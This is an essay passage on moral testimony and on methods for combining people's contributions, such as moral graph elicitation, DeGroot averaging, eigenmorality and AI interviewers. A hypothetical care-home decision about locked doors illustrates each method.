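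Critics of Young accept that stories and greetings have a place in political communication but deny that they can serve the purpose she gives them. They have a point about decisions. A story about one night can show the managers a drawback of a lock that they had missed, but it can't show that the drawback outweighs the benefits. Young's additions are most useful if the managers use them to bring evidence into the discussion and weigh it later.

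### Deferring to the resident

Suppose the resident now says, without explanation, that a locked door is degrading. The managers could simply believe him. This would be *moral deference*, which means accepting a moral judgment because someone else made it, without understanding the reasons for it. Many philosophers find moral deference suspect, though they don't have the same objection to deferring to a plumber about plumbing.

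Pearlman and Williams (2022), in *Why You Ought to Defer*, argue that people normally have a duty to defer when a member of a marginalized group to which they do not belong describes an experience of being marginalized. Their main example is a restaurant owner who marks an all-gender toilet with a mermaid or an alien. A non-binary person tells the owner that such signs are harmful and gives no reason. The owner has good reason to believe this on three conditions:

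1. The owner justifiably thinks that the speaker knows more about the matter.
2. The owner has no good overriding reason to reject the claim.
3. The owner should trust the speaker on this subject, which rules out withholding trust because of prejudice.

There is also a moral reason to defer, because refusing can show disrespect to someone whose group has long met with disbelief.

Pearlman and Williams separate believing a claim from acting on it. A player with two seconds left to defuse a digital bomb presses the button her teammates name, even though they have often been wrong. In another case, a friend who once lied about a related matter says that a teacher molested her. Her listener may reasonably withhold belief, but should still comfort her and warn her about sexual violence in a film. On their account, belief is all or nothing, but people can act on a claim to varying degrees. Managers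 who are still unsure whether locks are degrading could therefore give the resident a key to his own corridor.

A conflicting consensus within the group can defeat the duty, as can contradictory testimony from equally credible members. A speaker's history of trauma cannot defeat it by itself. The listener needs a specific reason for doubt, such as a diagnosed condition that has erased the speaker's memory of the event.

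On these terms, the managers should accept that being locked in degraded the resident. But he has less authority about other people, including those with dementia, so the managers can defer to him about the humiliation without committing themselves to opening the doors.

Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, argues that philosophers should sometimes take moral claims on trust. When he was teaching philosophy in an English prison, a man he calls Nick told him that going several years without being offered a boiled egg was a real injustice. Chamberlain believed him, though he still cannot fully explain why it was unjust. He doubts that the staff meant any harm, and boiling eggs safely for a whole prison may be difficult. But he suspects that a small deprivation feels different on top of many others, and he has no experience from which to judge how different.

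Chamberlain considers whether philosophers could treat such statements as data and test them like any others. He thinks this would often fail, because philosophers start from arguments and framings familiar in their discipline, and these may leave out what the speaker noticed. As evidence, he notes that disabled people, not philosophers, recognised the wrongs of institutional care. This history shows that philosophers have missed wrongs that the people affected could see, but it is less decisive than it looks, since people remember the complaints that turned out to be right and forget many that did not.

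Chamberlain asks for something milder than the word "defer" suggests. Philosophers should begin by trusting that the injustice exists, then examine the matter over a long period with the people who reported it, and they may find that their trust was mistaken. The ethicist could therefore question the resident's claim in March, as long as she had not dismissed it in January for lack of an argument.

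### Trying to understand him

Alison Hills is a leading critic of moral deference. She accepts that testimony can give a listener moral knowledge, but thinks the listener should want moral understanding, which requires a set of abilities. Chamberlain lists six. Someone who understands why a locked door is degrading can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it is;
2. explain it in her own words;
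3. reach the conclusion when she has only the reason;
4. reach the right conclusion from a similar reason in a similar case;
5. supply the reason when she has only the conclusion;
6. supply the right reason for a similar conclusion.

Hills also holds that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the right reasons, which requires understanding them.

For the managers, the ability to handle similar cases matters most. If they open the doors only because the resident told them to, they will have to go back to the resident each time a supplier offers an alternative, such as an alarm that sounds whenever someone goes out or a mural that disguises the exit as a bookcase. If they understand that the humiliation lay in having to ask permission, they may conclude that the alarm is better than the lock, and the mural perhaps worse, because it deceives people.

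Empathy is one way to take in a resident's testimony. A manager imagines being in the corridor at three in the morning as the resident, feels some of what he felt, and asks whether the facts justify the feeling. This can persuade someone who would have dismissed his statement alone. She can do this without feeling exactly what he felt, as long as she sees how having to ask for a key fits with the other ways the home treats residents as children.

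Empathy can also backfire. Another manager thinks of his own front door, which he locks every night, and feels safe. He now believes he has tried out the resident's experience and found nothing wrong with it, though he may only have pictured the wrong door. This makes him less likely to accept the claim than if he had never tried. Defenders of empathy can accept this danger and still recommend the attempt, as long as believing the speaker doesn't depend on its success.

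### Asking him for reasons

The managers could also ask the resident what was degrading about the door. He might say that he was seventy-eight and had to ask a girl of twenty if he could look at the rain. His answer would be a better guide to the alternatives than anything the managers could imagine.

Pearlman and Williams think that marginalized people can generally give reasons for what they say, but may not have the time or may not want to. A listener may ask for reasons but should be prepared for a refusal. Chamberlain doubts that people can usually give reasons at all. He cites experiments in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt described odd but harmless acts to people. Most condemned the acts at once, and many would not change their minds even though they could not explain their judgment. Chamberlain infers that a person without an argument may still have good reasons. A sceptic could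 use the same experiments to suggest that confident judgments are sometimes unfounded.

On either reading, if the resident can't give a reason, his statement should keep whatever credibility it had before the managers asked. If he does give one, they have learned something more. They should also put the same question to the manager who says that locks make people feel safe, since she may have no better answer. A workable order is to believe the resident provisionally, try to understand him, and then invite him to give reasons without requiring them, because demanding reasons first would favour whoever had prepared some.

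### Testimony that never reaches the managers

All of this assumes that the resident has spoken and that somebody has listened. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, collect the terms that philosophers use for the ways this can fail. In the care home they would look like this:

- *Testimonial injustice*, Miranda Fricker's term, occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than he deserves. A manager assumes that the resident is confused because he is old.
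- *Testimonial quieting*, from Kristie Dotson, occurs when an audience does not recognise the speaker as someone who knows anything. Staff put their questions about him to his daughter.
- *Testimonial smothering*, also from Dotson, occurs when a speaker holds back because he expects a hostile reception. With the night staff in the room, he says that the door was "all right".
- *Hermeneutical injustice*, again from Fricker, occurs when people lack the concepts to make sense of what happened to them, as Carmita Wood did when the official asked why she had left her job.
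- *Epistemic exploitation*, from Nora Berenstain, occurs when others press people to explain their own oppression, usually without paying them or noticing the strain.

Quaresmini and colleagues want to measure such failures in online systems that rank and moderate what people post. They define each one as a gap,

Δ = |I\* − I|,

where *I\** is the ideal condition and *I* is the actual one. For testimonial injustice, *I\** is how reliable the speaker is and *I* is how much credibility he gets. If the resident is right about 80 per cent of what he reports and a manager treats him as right about 50 per cent, the gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. For smothering, *I\** is what he could have shared in safe conditions and *I* is what he did share.

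The definition is clear, but the managers could seldom use it. To fill in the first figure, they need to know how reliable he is, and they can check that against the door log only for matters such as waiting times. Smothering is even harder to measure, because there is no record of the missing testimony. The managers would do better to change the conditions in which he speaks.

There is evidence that people's answers depend on who is asking. *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups* cites research in which Black survey respondents gave answers closer to average white opinion when a white interviewer questioned them in person. Someone who has lived in a locked home could therefore interview the resident in private, away from anyone who controls his medicines or meals. If he has no word for what was wrong, the interviewer can ask when he first noticed it and what he did next, and leave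 naming it until he has met others who went through the same thing.

Such care adds to the burden on him unless the managers reduce that burden in other ways. Before they ask him anything, they can read what former residents have published. They can pay him for his time and let him stop whenever he likes. They can also record the interview, with his consent, so he does not have to relive those two years for every new committee.

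### What is wrong with stories

Stories let people without a theory contribute, but they bring biases of their own. Francesca Polletta and John Lee (2006), in *Is Telling Stories Good for Democracy?*, studied online discussions about how to rebuild Lower Manhattan after the attacks of September 11. Telling a story helped people with unpopular opinions get a sympathetic hearing. A story leaves its lesson partly open, so listeners could respond without immediately accepting or rejecting a position. But participants used stories less when they discussed technical policy matters, where stories seemed out of place.

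The care home could easily repeat this. The managers might listen sympathetically to stories in the morning, then discuss insurance and the price of locks after lunch without mentioning the stories again. To prevent this, they could attach a short note of the relevant accounts to each option on the afternoon's list, and vote on the option only after someone has read the note aloud.

Some people are also better at telling stories than others. One former resident can make a room go quiet by describing the key turning, while another, who had a worse time, says only "It was bad." A procedure that replaced arguments with stories would shift the advantage from people who reason fluently to people who narrate fluently, and they are often the same people. Giving every witness the same simple prompts would help, such as asking each to describe one ordinary night hour by hour. A helper or a language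 model could also write up the account of a witness who says little, but he would need to be able to reject the result if it no longer sounded true to him.

Vivid cases draw attention away from common ones. Everyone in the home remembers the resident who walked out in her nightdress last winter. Suppose that in the same year the staff refused 400 requests to go outside. Most of those refusals took under a minute and don't make a story. The managers will hear about one frightening night and forget 400 small humiliations unless someone reads out the figures along with the story. Figures would also limit the weight given to the story of the resident who waited two hours for a key on his worst night, if that had happened only once.

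Audiences also reward familiar plots. They respond better to a story about a cruel matron and a brave escape than to one from a man who was miserable among kind staff or a woman who was content. Witnesses notice which version holds people's attention, and organisers invite back those who tell it, which is a small-scale version of the elite capture that Táíwò describes. An interviewer can help counter this by asking every witness for something that does not fit the rest of the account. A resident who describes mistreatment may then mention that he liked the night nurse.

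### When witnesses from the same group disagree

The resident calls the locked door degrading, and the woman from another locked home says she slept better behind one. Pearlman and Williams hold that when two equally credible people give conflicting testimony, the listener has no duty to defer to either and should usually suspend belief and investigate further. If most of the group agree and one member dissents, the listener may defer to the consensus but should still listen to the dissenter. She must not defer to a witness just because they share her opinion.

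The managers could turn this advice into rules, and write them down before they hear anyone.

1. **Choose the witnesses first.** The managers settle how they will find former residents and how many they will hear, and then hear all of them. Otherwise a manager who wants locks can keep looking until she finds three contented people.

2. **Split each statement into what happened, how it felt and what follows for others.** "It degraded me" and "I slept better" do not conflict, because each describes one person's experience, and the managers can accept both. The conflict begins when the witnesses go on to say what a locked door does to people in general.

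3. **Look for a difference in circumstances.** The woman may have had her own key, or may have come from a street where burglars had twice broken in. If contented witnesses turn out to have had keys and unhappy ones did not, the managers have learned more from the disagreement than they would have from agreement.

4. **Discount a witness only for a specific reason, and apply the same test to everyone.** Trauma alone is not enough to set aside the resident's distress, nor adaptation alone the woman's contentment. Prejudice can be a specific reason. Chamberlain imagines women who accuse only their non-white flatmates of sexism, and thinks that a listener should then pause and investigate. A witness who objected to locks only when foreign staff held the keys would call for the same caution.

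5. **If the conflict remains, choose an arrangement that the managers can undo.** They might leave the doors unlocked for three months with a member of staff at the desk, and offer a bedroom lock to anyone who wants one. This acts partly on both witnesses' testimony without declaring either of them right. It is not available for every decision, and some residents may come to harm during a trial, so the managers should say in advance what would make them end it early.

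6. **Show each witness what the managers wrote down.** The resident may find that "degrading" has become "some concerns about dignity". He can ask for his own word back without having to explain why it is the right one.

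## Combining contributions without naming experts in advance

The managers now have the resident's account in his own words, the nurse's verdicts on twenty nights, the ethicist's arguments and two counts of forty ballots, and they need one decision about the doors. A plain vote would give the nurse's thirty years of experience the same weight as a visitor's first impression. Even a very large vote will go wrong if most voters share a mistake, which the jury theorem assumes they don't. Giving experts extra votes requires someone to name the experts. Several researchers have tried to avoid both problems by having participants judge one another's contributions, so that people who know more gain influence when others recognise what they know.

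### From an interview to a ranking

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed *moral graph elicitation*, a way to choose the values a language model should act on. It produces a *moral graph*, a network of values in which each link records that a majority judged one value wiser than another in a given context. The managers could use the same steps for the doors.

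It starts with an interview in which a chatbot gives the participant a hard question and asks what a good answer should take into account. Many people begin with a slogan or a rule. The chatbot then asks what they pay attention to when they make such choices, what good thing the rule protects, or when they last lived by it. If they can't think of an occasion, it asks about someone they admire and what that person would notice. The resident might begin with "Locks are for prisons" and end by describing how he had to ask a girl of twenty if he could look at the rain.

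The chatbot turns the answers into a values card, a short list of what the participant attends to. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues count something as a value only if it matters to the person beyond its usefulness. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants a place that is open and allows an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy is a value. The cards also distinguish between people who use the same word for different things. One person who values honesty watches for doubts about her evidence, another for ways that a listener could misunderstand him, and a third for whether the words feel true as she says them.

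Before the participant sees the card, software checks for an existing card with the same meaning. If there is one, the software shows that card instead and asks the participant how well it represents what they care about. Participants can edit their card until they are satisfied with it. The resident's card might say "moments when a grown person has to ask permission for something ordinary".

This format removes some of the advantage of fluency, because the chatbot writes the resident's card and the ethicist's card in the same plain prose, and other participants judge the cards without meeting the speakers. The nurse may fare worse. She might say that the man she let out had his coat on while the other kept touching the wall. These signs help her predict who will settle, but a chatbot that keeps only what matters for its own sake would drop them. Her card might then contain only "what each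 person needs tonight", which a careless colleague could also endorse.

Next, a language model looks for pairs of cards in which one value might be a wiser version of the other. For each pair, it writes a story about an invented person who used to live by the first value and now lives by the second. In one story, a parent who wanted to instil discipline comes to see that the point of discipline was to help the child achieve something, and that curiosity does this better. Each participant reads three stories and answers whether the person became wiser, with "not sure" as an option. The new value counts as wiser, rather than just a different interest, only if it clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old value in that context.

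If most voters answer yes, the software links the old value to the new one. It discards the link if a substantial minority thinks the change went the other way or if the answers are too scattered, according to *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the project, from October 2023. At that stage, 71 possible links had enough votes to consider, and the software discarded two because voters disagreed about the direction.

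Finally, the software ranks the values with PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages. PageRank gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the referrals, rather than having everyone in the world vote for a candidate.

### One value on one prompt

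In the trial, 500 Americans, matched to the country's population by age, sex and political affiliation, talked to a GPT-4 chatbot. Each chose one of three prompts: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he won't do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. Half the participants finished within 15 minutes, and 97 per cent got a card. The graph contained 85 distinct values and 100 links.

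Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether the method would bring forward the values of people with relevant experience. They had a language model search the transcripts for participants who said they had had an abortion or considered one. It found 60 conversations, which produced 20 values. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 of the conversations (22 per cent). As the researchers added votes from more participants, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes.

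A designer would hope for this pattern, but it provides very little evidence. The abstract says that the process "often" brings expert values to the top, but the test followed only one value on one prompt. More than three quarters of the 60 conversations led to other values, and the rise of "Informed Autonomy" doesn't show how those values fared. Autonomy also appeals to many Americans who have never considered an abortion, so it might have risen even if nobody with experience had taken part. Nobody checked independently whether it was the wiser answer.

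One published transcript shows how the values of people with relevant experience can be outranked. The participant began by calling abortion murder. She later said that as a student she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, but had since changed her mind. She therefore appears to have had the kind of experience the test was about. The chatbot wrote her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their own beliefs. She objected more than once that she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false religion, and accepted the card only for fellow Christians. The chatbot ended the interview without adding that limit to the card. In the finished graph, a value called "Faith-anchored personal growth" outranked hers. That value may well be wiser, but people with experience of the question disagreed with each other, and the voters who chose between their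 values were judging stories.

When the researchers showed participants where their value was in the graph, 89 per cent thought the position was fair. Participants also rated the process above two comparison exercises on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on each other's statements. The Institute cautioned that participants were rating only the process, and expected satisfaction to fall once a moral graph had consequences that some of them disliked.

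Participants judged cards wise for their own prompt about equally often whether the cards had been written for a different prompt (38.3 per cent) or for that one (38.2 per cent). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. It could also mean that the cards had lost whatever was specific to the original situation. For example, if a card about locked doors applies equally well to homework, it probably no longer contains what the resident knew. The similar figures are also less surprising because the software had selected cards close to each participant's own value.

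The stories are the weakest step, because the researchers designed the prompts to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that the model's biases could enter here and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway voters. The managers could test this by showing a different group the reverse story, in which someone moves from curiosity to discipline. If both groups say the person became wiser, they are responding to the writing. The interview could influence people too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values (2026)*, a session of chatbot conversations changed how participants rated eight immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and the changes were still there about two weeks later.

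### What came after the trial

The Meaning Alignment Institute planned a graph with 100 prompts and participants from around the world, followed by a version of ChatGPT trained on it. Its next steps relied more on machine-generated data. In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to train an open model on synthetic data and warned that a moral graph might have to be bigger than expected before it improved on existing methods. In 2024 the Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small language model. Another model made its training data by working out what was worth attending to in each situation and writing answers accordingly. Nobody who had lived through those situations had to contribute, so *WiseLLama-8B* doesn't test whether the method can capture what people learn from experience.

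*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) treats the moral graph as one example of a *thick model of value*, which specifies what form a value must take without specifying which values are right. A list of preferences is thin by comparison because it records which options someone prefers but not why. Free text is too vague, since a statement like "The AI should be fun" can mean almost anything.

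Two of the constraints Edelman and colleagues suggest are relevant to the doors. A designer could accept a value only if it came from people grappling with a real moral situation, which would favour the resident over someone who had only read about locks. She could also require each new value to correct or complete an older one, as the links in a moral graph do. They compare these constraints to a grammar, which lets speakers choose what to say. But a grammar can also make some things impossible to say, as it did with the coat and the wall. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", and say it is an open question whether moral graph elicitation can work for larger and more diverse populations.

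### How one link decides the ranking

A small invented graph shows what PageRank adds to a vote count. Three of its five values are little more than slogans: "Safety first", "Respect their rights" and "Treat them like family". Voters judge each less wise than G, which is to weigh each resident's risk against his freedom. They judge G less wise than E, the value on the former residents' cards, which is to notice when a grown person has to ask permission for something ordinary. So G has three incoming links and E has one.

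A value's score is the share of her time that a reader moving around this graph would spend on it. On 85 per cent of her moves she follows a link to a wiser value, and on the other 15 per cent she jumps to one of the five values at random (0.85 is the *damping factor*). E has no outgoing link, so from there she always jumps.

She can reach a slogan only by jumping. If each slogan scores *s*, then

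s = 0.15/5 + 0.85 × E/5 = 0.03 + 0.17E.

She can reach G by jumping or from any of the slogans, and E by jumping or from G:

G = s + 0.85 × 3s = 3.55s

E = s + 0.85 × G ≈ 4.02s

The five scores add up to 1, so 3s + 3.55s + 4.02s = 1. This makes *s* about 0.095, G 0.34 and E 0.38. E, the residents' value, ranks first even though G has three times as many links, because E receives most of G's score. The table shows what happens if the voters take a different view of the link from G to E.

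| How voters compare G and E | Each slogan | G | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| They judge E wiser | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| They judge G wiser | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| They disagree, so there is no link | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

If voters reverse the link, E falls level with the slogans, even though the residents know as much as they did before. PageRank can therefore promote an insight that few people had, but only if most people recognise it once they see it.

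Sometimes they will. Someone who has never had to ask for a key may see the point as soon as she reads about the rain. But if Huck Finn's neighbours had read a story about a boy who stopped returning runaway slaves and started standing by his friend, most would have said that he had become less wise. Walter and Mossner's outsider, who couldn't see what was wrong with a remark about a woman's smile, might vote the same way about a story of harassment.

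If voters judge G wiser than the slogan "Safety first" and E wiser than G, PageRank also counts this as support for E over the slogan, although nobody compared the two. Klingefjord and colleagues found that this inference seemed to hold across one step in their data and called for more research on longer chains. The managers could check it by asking some participants to compare E with the slogan directly.

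### Consensus by mutual respect

In an older method, people assign weights to one another instead of to one another's values. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013) traces the method to work in the 1950s and credits the statistician Morris DeGroot with popularising it in 1974. The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner defended it in 1981 as a rational way to reach agreement.

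Each member states a number and divides a total weight of 1 among all the members, themselves included, according to how much they respect each person's judgment on the matter. Each member then replaces their number with the weighted average of all the numbers, using their own weights, and the group repeats this step with the same weights. If every member gives every member some weight, the numbers converge on a single figure.

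For example, the resident and four others rate from 0 to 100 how strongly the humiliation of asking for a key should count against a lock. The resident says 80 and the others say 20. Each of the others gives him a weight of 0.2, while he gives himself 0.7 and divides the remaining 0.3 among them. After one round he is at 62 and they are at 32. After two rounds he is at 53 and they are at 38, and eventually all five settle on 44.

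That result gives the resident 40 per cent of the influence over the final figure. In general, if every other member gives him weight *r* and he gives away a total of *g*, his share *c* has two parts. He keeps 1 − g of his own share, and receives a fraction *r* of everyone else's:

c = (1 − g)c + r(1 − c), so c = r/(r + g).

With *r* at 0.2 and *g* at 0.3, his share is 0.2/0.5, or 0.40. If the others respect him less and give him only 0.05 each, his share drops to 0.05/0.35, or 0.14, and the group settles on 29 instead of 44, even though he has given the same evidence.

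Prejudice affects the resident's influence through *r*, the weight the others give him. If they discount him because he is old, they commit a testimonial injustice, and the averaging repeats it every round. *The epistemic dimension of algorithmic fairness* (2025) proposes that a group is fair when each person has as much influence as he would have if nobody were biased. If an unbiased group would have given the resident a weight of 0.2, he should have 40 per cent of the influence, but he has only 14 per cent. To use this standard, though, the managers would have to know what weight he deserves.

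People may react against an outsider's opinion instead of just ignoring it. *Opinion dynamics and wisdom under out-group discrimination* (2013) models people who follow members of their own group and deliberately move away from the opinions of another group. In such a group, every good point the resident makes would push the staff further from it. The model draws on experiments in which people discriminated even between groups that researchers had labelled at random. There is weaker evidence that people move away from the opinions of those they dislike. Even without hostility, the resident's opinion may count for less because it differs from the staff's, since in some models people trust those who already agree with them.

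The formula also gives more influence to people who are sure of themselves. If the others each give the resident 0.2 but he is modest and gives away 0.6, his share falls to 0.25. If he gives away only 0.1, it rises to 0.67, and if he gives away nothing, the group ends up adopting his initial view. Stubbornness helps him even more if the others are prejudiced against him. If they give him only 0.05 each, he must give away no more than 0.075 to keep 40 per cent of the influence. The nurse, who readily admits that she might have misread a man, would lose influence to an ethicist who never admits to being unsure.

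Lehrer defended the method by arguing that anyone who refuses to average is in effect giving everyone else a weight of zero, which is dogmatic. That is a reasonable complaint about someone who claims to respect her colleagues and then ignores them, but a person can also listen to them, adjust once and stop. Further rounds of averaging add no new information about locks and mostly favor whoever moved least.

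Repetition makes more sense when the group is choosing what to do and the weights express how much members care about each other's wishes. If the resident hardly changes his position after two rounds, the others may realise that the door matters far more to him than to them, and want to give way. But a manager who doesn't care what anyone else wants will hardly change position either, and the group can't distinguish the two cases from the averages.

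The economists Golub and Jackson (2010) studied when this kind of averaging leads to the truth, assuming that group members start with estimates scattered around the correct answer. Roughly, a large group gets it right if no single member keeps a noticeable share of the influence as the group grows. This supports spreading influence widely when everyone has a rough estimate of the same thing, such as how many residents fall each winter. It gives much less support when one person has seen something the others have not, because spreading influence evenly would then dilute the best evidence.

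### Eigenmorality

*Eigenmorality*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, applies similar mathematics to how people treat each other. He begins with a circular definition, that a moral person cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. To break the circle, he gives everyone equal credit at the start. People then earn credit by cooperating with others, and earn more if those others have a lot of credit. He repeats the calculation until the amounts of credit stop changing. These amounts form the principal eigenvector of the table of who cooperated with whom, hence the name.

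Aaronson's former student Tyler Singer-Clark tried this on computer programs playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. He used two versions of the score. One never penalises kindness, and a program that always cooperated ranked first. The other also rewards players for punishing those who mistreat good players, and under that version the same program scored below the median. Aaronson accepts that choosing between such versions is a moral judgment.

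He also describes a case in which both versions give badly wrong results. Ninety-eight per cent of a population are always kind to each other and always cruel to the other 2 per cent, whom they pick out by some trivial feature. The 2 per cent are kind to each other and hostile to the majority in return. By either measure, the majority is almost perfectly good and the minority almost perfectly evil. In a care home, staff and relatives who are pleasant to one another but dismissive of the residents would score well, while a resident who swears at them would score badly.

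Aaronson's proposed fix is to record who started it. This would help if the door log shows that staff refused the resident forty times before he first swore at them, but less if staff were dismissive in ways that no log records.

The moral graph has an advantage over both this method and DeGroot's because voters score cards rather than people, so the value of a resident whom nobody likes can still rank first. But voters who don't know whose card they are scoring also don't know that the person spent two years behind a locked door, which might have been a good reason to take the card seriously.

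Aaronson went on to imagine an "eigendemocracy", in which people rate whom they trust on each subject and the most trusted have the most say. He thinks its biggest problem is cheating. PageRank worked for Google because people already linked to web pages for their own reasons. If the managers collected trust ratings only to decide about the doors, anyone who wanted locks could declare trust in others who wanted them. They would get more honest ratings from choices that people make for other purposes, such as which nurse the staff call when a resident is frightened.

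### Reserved weight and vetoes

If the majority may fail to recognise what the residents know, the managers could reserve some influence for them. In the DeGroot model, the managers could require every other member to give the resident a weight of at least 0.2. He would then have at least his 40 per cent of the influence whatever the others thought of him, as long as he still gave them a total weight of 0.3.

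In the moral graph, they could send more of the wandering reader's jumps to E. This has little effect while voters judge G wiser, because E then passes most of its score to G. E would overtake G only if more than 85 per cent of all her jumps landed on it. Without a link between the two values, E would need just under half.

By reserving weight, the managers also lose the attraction of these methods, because they are again naming the experts in advance. They have to decide who counts as a former resident, and how to divide the weight between the man who hated the lock and the woman who slept better behind it. Mistakes keep their reserved weight too, so if the man badly misjudges how often people with dementia come to harm outdoors, 40 per cent of his error goes into the group's estimate. The managers could limit such errors by reserving weight only on questions that his experience bears on,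 such as how humiliating it is to ask for a key, and using the home's records for the rest.

The Institute's rule against contested links is already a mild veto, since a substantial minority can stop the majority from declaring the minority's value less wise. In the example, this raises E only from 0.12 to 0.13, and G still wins easily. Anyone else can use the same rule, so relatives who want locks could contest the link from G to E, which would cut E from 0.38 to 0.13 and put G first. A group as small as Aaronson's 2 per cent would be too small to block anything.

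Aaronson would let even a tiny minority block a decision if the majority strongly trusts its members on the subject. This could work well for the scientific experts he has in mind, but it would give no veto to residents whom the staff consider confused, and they may need one most.

The managers could instead give former residents an outright veto. A veto keeps the existing arrangement in place when people fail to agree, so its effect depends on what that arrangement is. If the doors are unlocked now, the residents can keep them unlocked, but if they are locked, a few residents who have grown used to the lock can keep everyone in. A veto could also leave the doors open in January with nobody at the desk. A power to delay would be less risky. Former residents could hold up a decision for a month, and the managers would have to answer their objection in writing before going ahead.

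Before changing anyone's weight, the managers could count the votes on each link separately for people who have lived behind a locked door and for everyone else. Suppose 70 per cent of the former residents thought the person in the story became wiser by moving from G to E, and 35 per cent of the others agreed. If the former residents are a tenth of the voters, the combined figure is below 40 per cent, and the graph would have no link to E. The managers can then ask those who voted no what they took the story to be about, and have a former resident rewrite it. If the second version persuades them, the first was a poor account of what the residents knew.

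## Using AI to interview, simulate and judge people

A few managers can interview forty former residents themselves, but a procedure for all of humanity would need billions of interviews. The moral graph trial used GPT-4 for its interviews even though it had only 500 participants. An AI could also predict how people would answer questions nobody has time to ask them, and judge how much weight each contribution deserves. Its faults differ across these three jobs, so a designer can use it for one and not the others.

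### The AI as interviewer

The resident managed only two sentences in the managers' meeting. A chatbot could talk with him all evening, with no ethicist waiting to reply, and keep asking what happened next. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat about seeking help with their studies, led either by a trained but inexpert human interviewer or by a small AI model. Both types of interviewer asked the same main questions and added their own follow-ups.

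The AI took about 3 seconds to ask its next question, while the humans took 39. It asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the humans, and collected 65 per cent more text. Students gave the AI shorter individual answers, though that difference may be due to chance. Two coders scored how concrete the answers were on a scale of 1 to 5. The averages were close, at 3.6 for the AI and 3.8 for the humans, but the experiment was too small to rule out a human advantage of about three quarters of a point.

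Five of the 20 students who talked to the AI skipped questions, while none of the 21 who talked to a human did. Refusing to answer a machine may feel less rude, which would help a resident who doesn't want to relive a particular night. The students may also have skipped questions because the follow-ups became repetitive. On the first day the AI repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview, so Guven and colleagues discarded that day's AI interviews and revised the system. A student will probably recognise a malfunction like this, but a resident whom people already treat as confused may think the mistake is his.

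University students are also used to explaining themselves in writing. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI hold spoken interviews with 1,052 American adults from a wide range of backgrounds. The AI asked them to tell their life stories and followed up on their answers. The interviews lasted about two hours and averaged 6,491 words, so many people will talk to a machine at length, at least when researchers pay them. Neither study compared people who do badly in debate with people who do well. The managers could make that comparison by noting what each witness tells the AI but did not say in the meeting.

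The resident should be able to speak rather than type if writing is hard for him. According to *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents answered in different styles when typing and speaking, but rated both types of interview well.

Papers disagree about using AI to interview people on sensitive subjects. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them for topics such as money and sexuality, where people may shade their answers to look better to a human. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns against using them as the only method for sensitive topics or ones that need deep emotional engagement. They can both be right if AI interviewers suit embarrassing topics and human interviewers suit distressing ones. The resident who said the door was "all right" while the night staff were listening might be franker with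 a machine, but he needs a person in the room if talking about those two years upsets him.

### What happens to people's words

An AI interviewer usually summarises what it hears, and *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* cautions that summaries can omit, reorganise or alter details. One result suggests the damage is small. Park and colleagues had a model turn their interview transcripts into bullet points, which removed people's own way of speaking. Accuracy in predicting the same people's survey answers fell only from 69.4 per cent with the transcripts to 68.7 per cent with the bullet points.

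But a survey covers only the questions its designers thought of. A summary that reduced the resident's story about the rain to "values autonomy" might predict his survey answers just as well, but it would no longer help the managers choose between an alarm and a disguised door.

The obvious safeguard is to show people the AI's picture of them and let them correct it. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tried this with 20 people who had exchanged messages with a chatbot for a month. In a two-hour session, each participant examined a map of their conversation topics, read replies the AI had written in their voice, and compared its estimate of their values with their own questionnaire answers. The AI tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Participants complained that it read too much into passing remarks, missed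 cultural nuance and relied on stereotypes. Errors that go in the same direction for most people would not cancel out across billions of them.

Inspection helped participants catch some of these errors but may have introduced others. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the experiment, reports that five of the 20 preferred the AI's portrait to the one from their own questionnaire. Some had good reasons. One woman realised she had misread questions, and another said Korean habits led her to choose middling answers. Others found the AI's written reasoning so persuasive that they revised their view of themselves on the spot.

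A person's approval is therefore weak evidence that a portrait is accurate, and it is weakest when someone who cannot put his own views into words is shown a fluent description of them. The experiment also included a check that the managers could copy. Participants rated several sets of replies without knowing how the AI had produced them, including one set based on the opposite of their values. They agreed with 77 per cent of the replies based on their chats and 25 per cent of those based on the opposite values. The managers could add a false card to the resident's true ones. If he accepts it too, he is probably being polite, and they should go back to the recording.

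### The AI as simulator

After one long interview with the resident, later committees could put their questions to a model of him instead of interviewing him again. CEV would also depend on such models.

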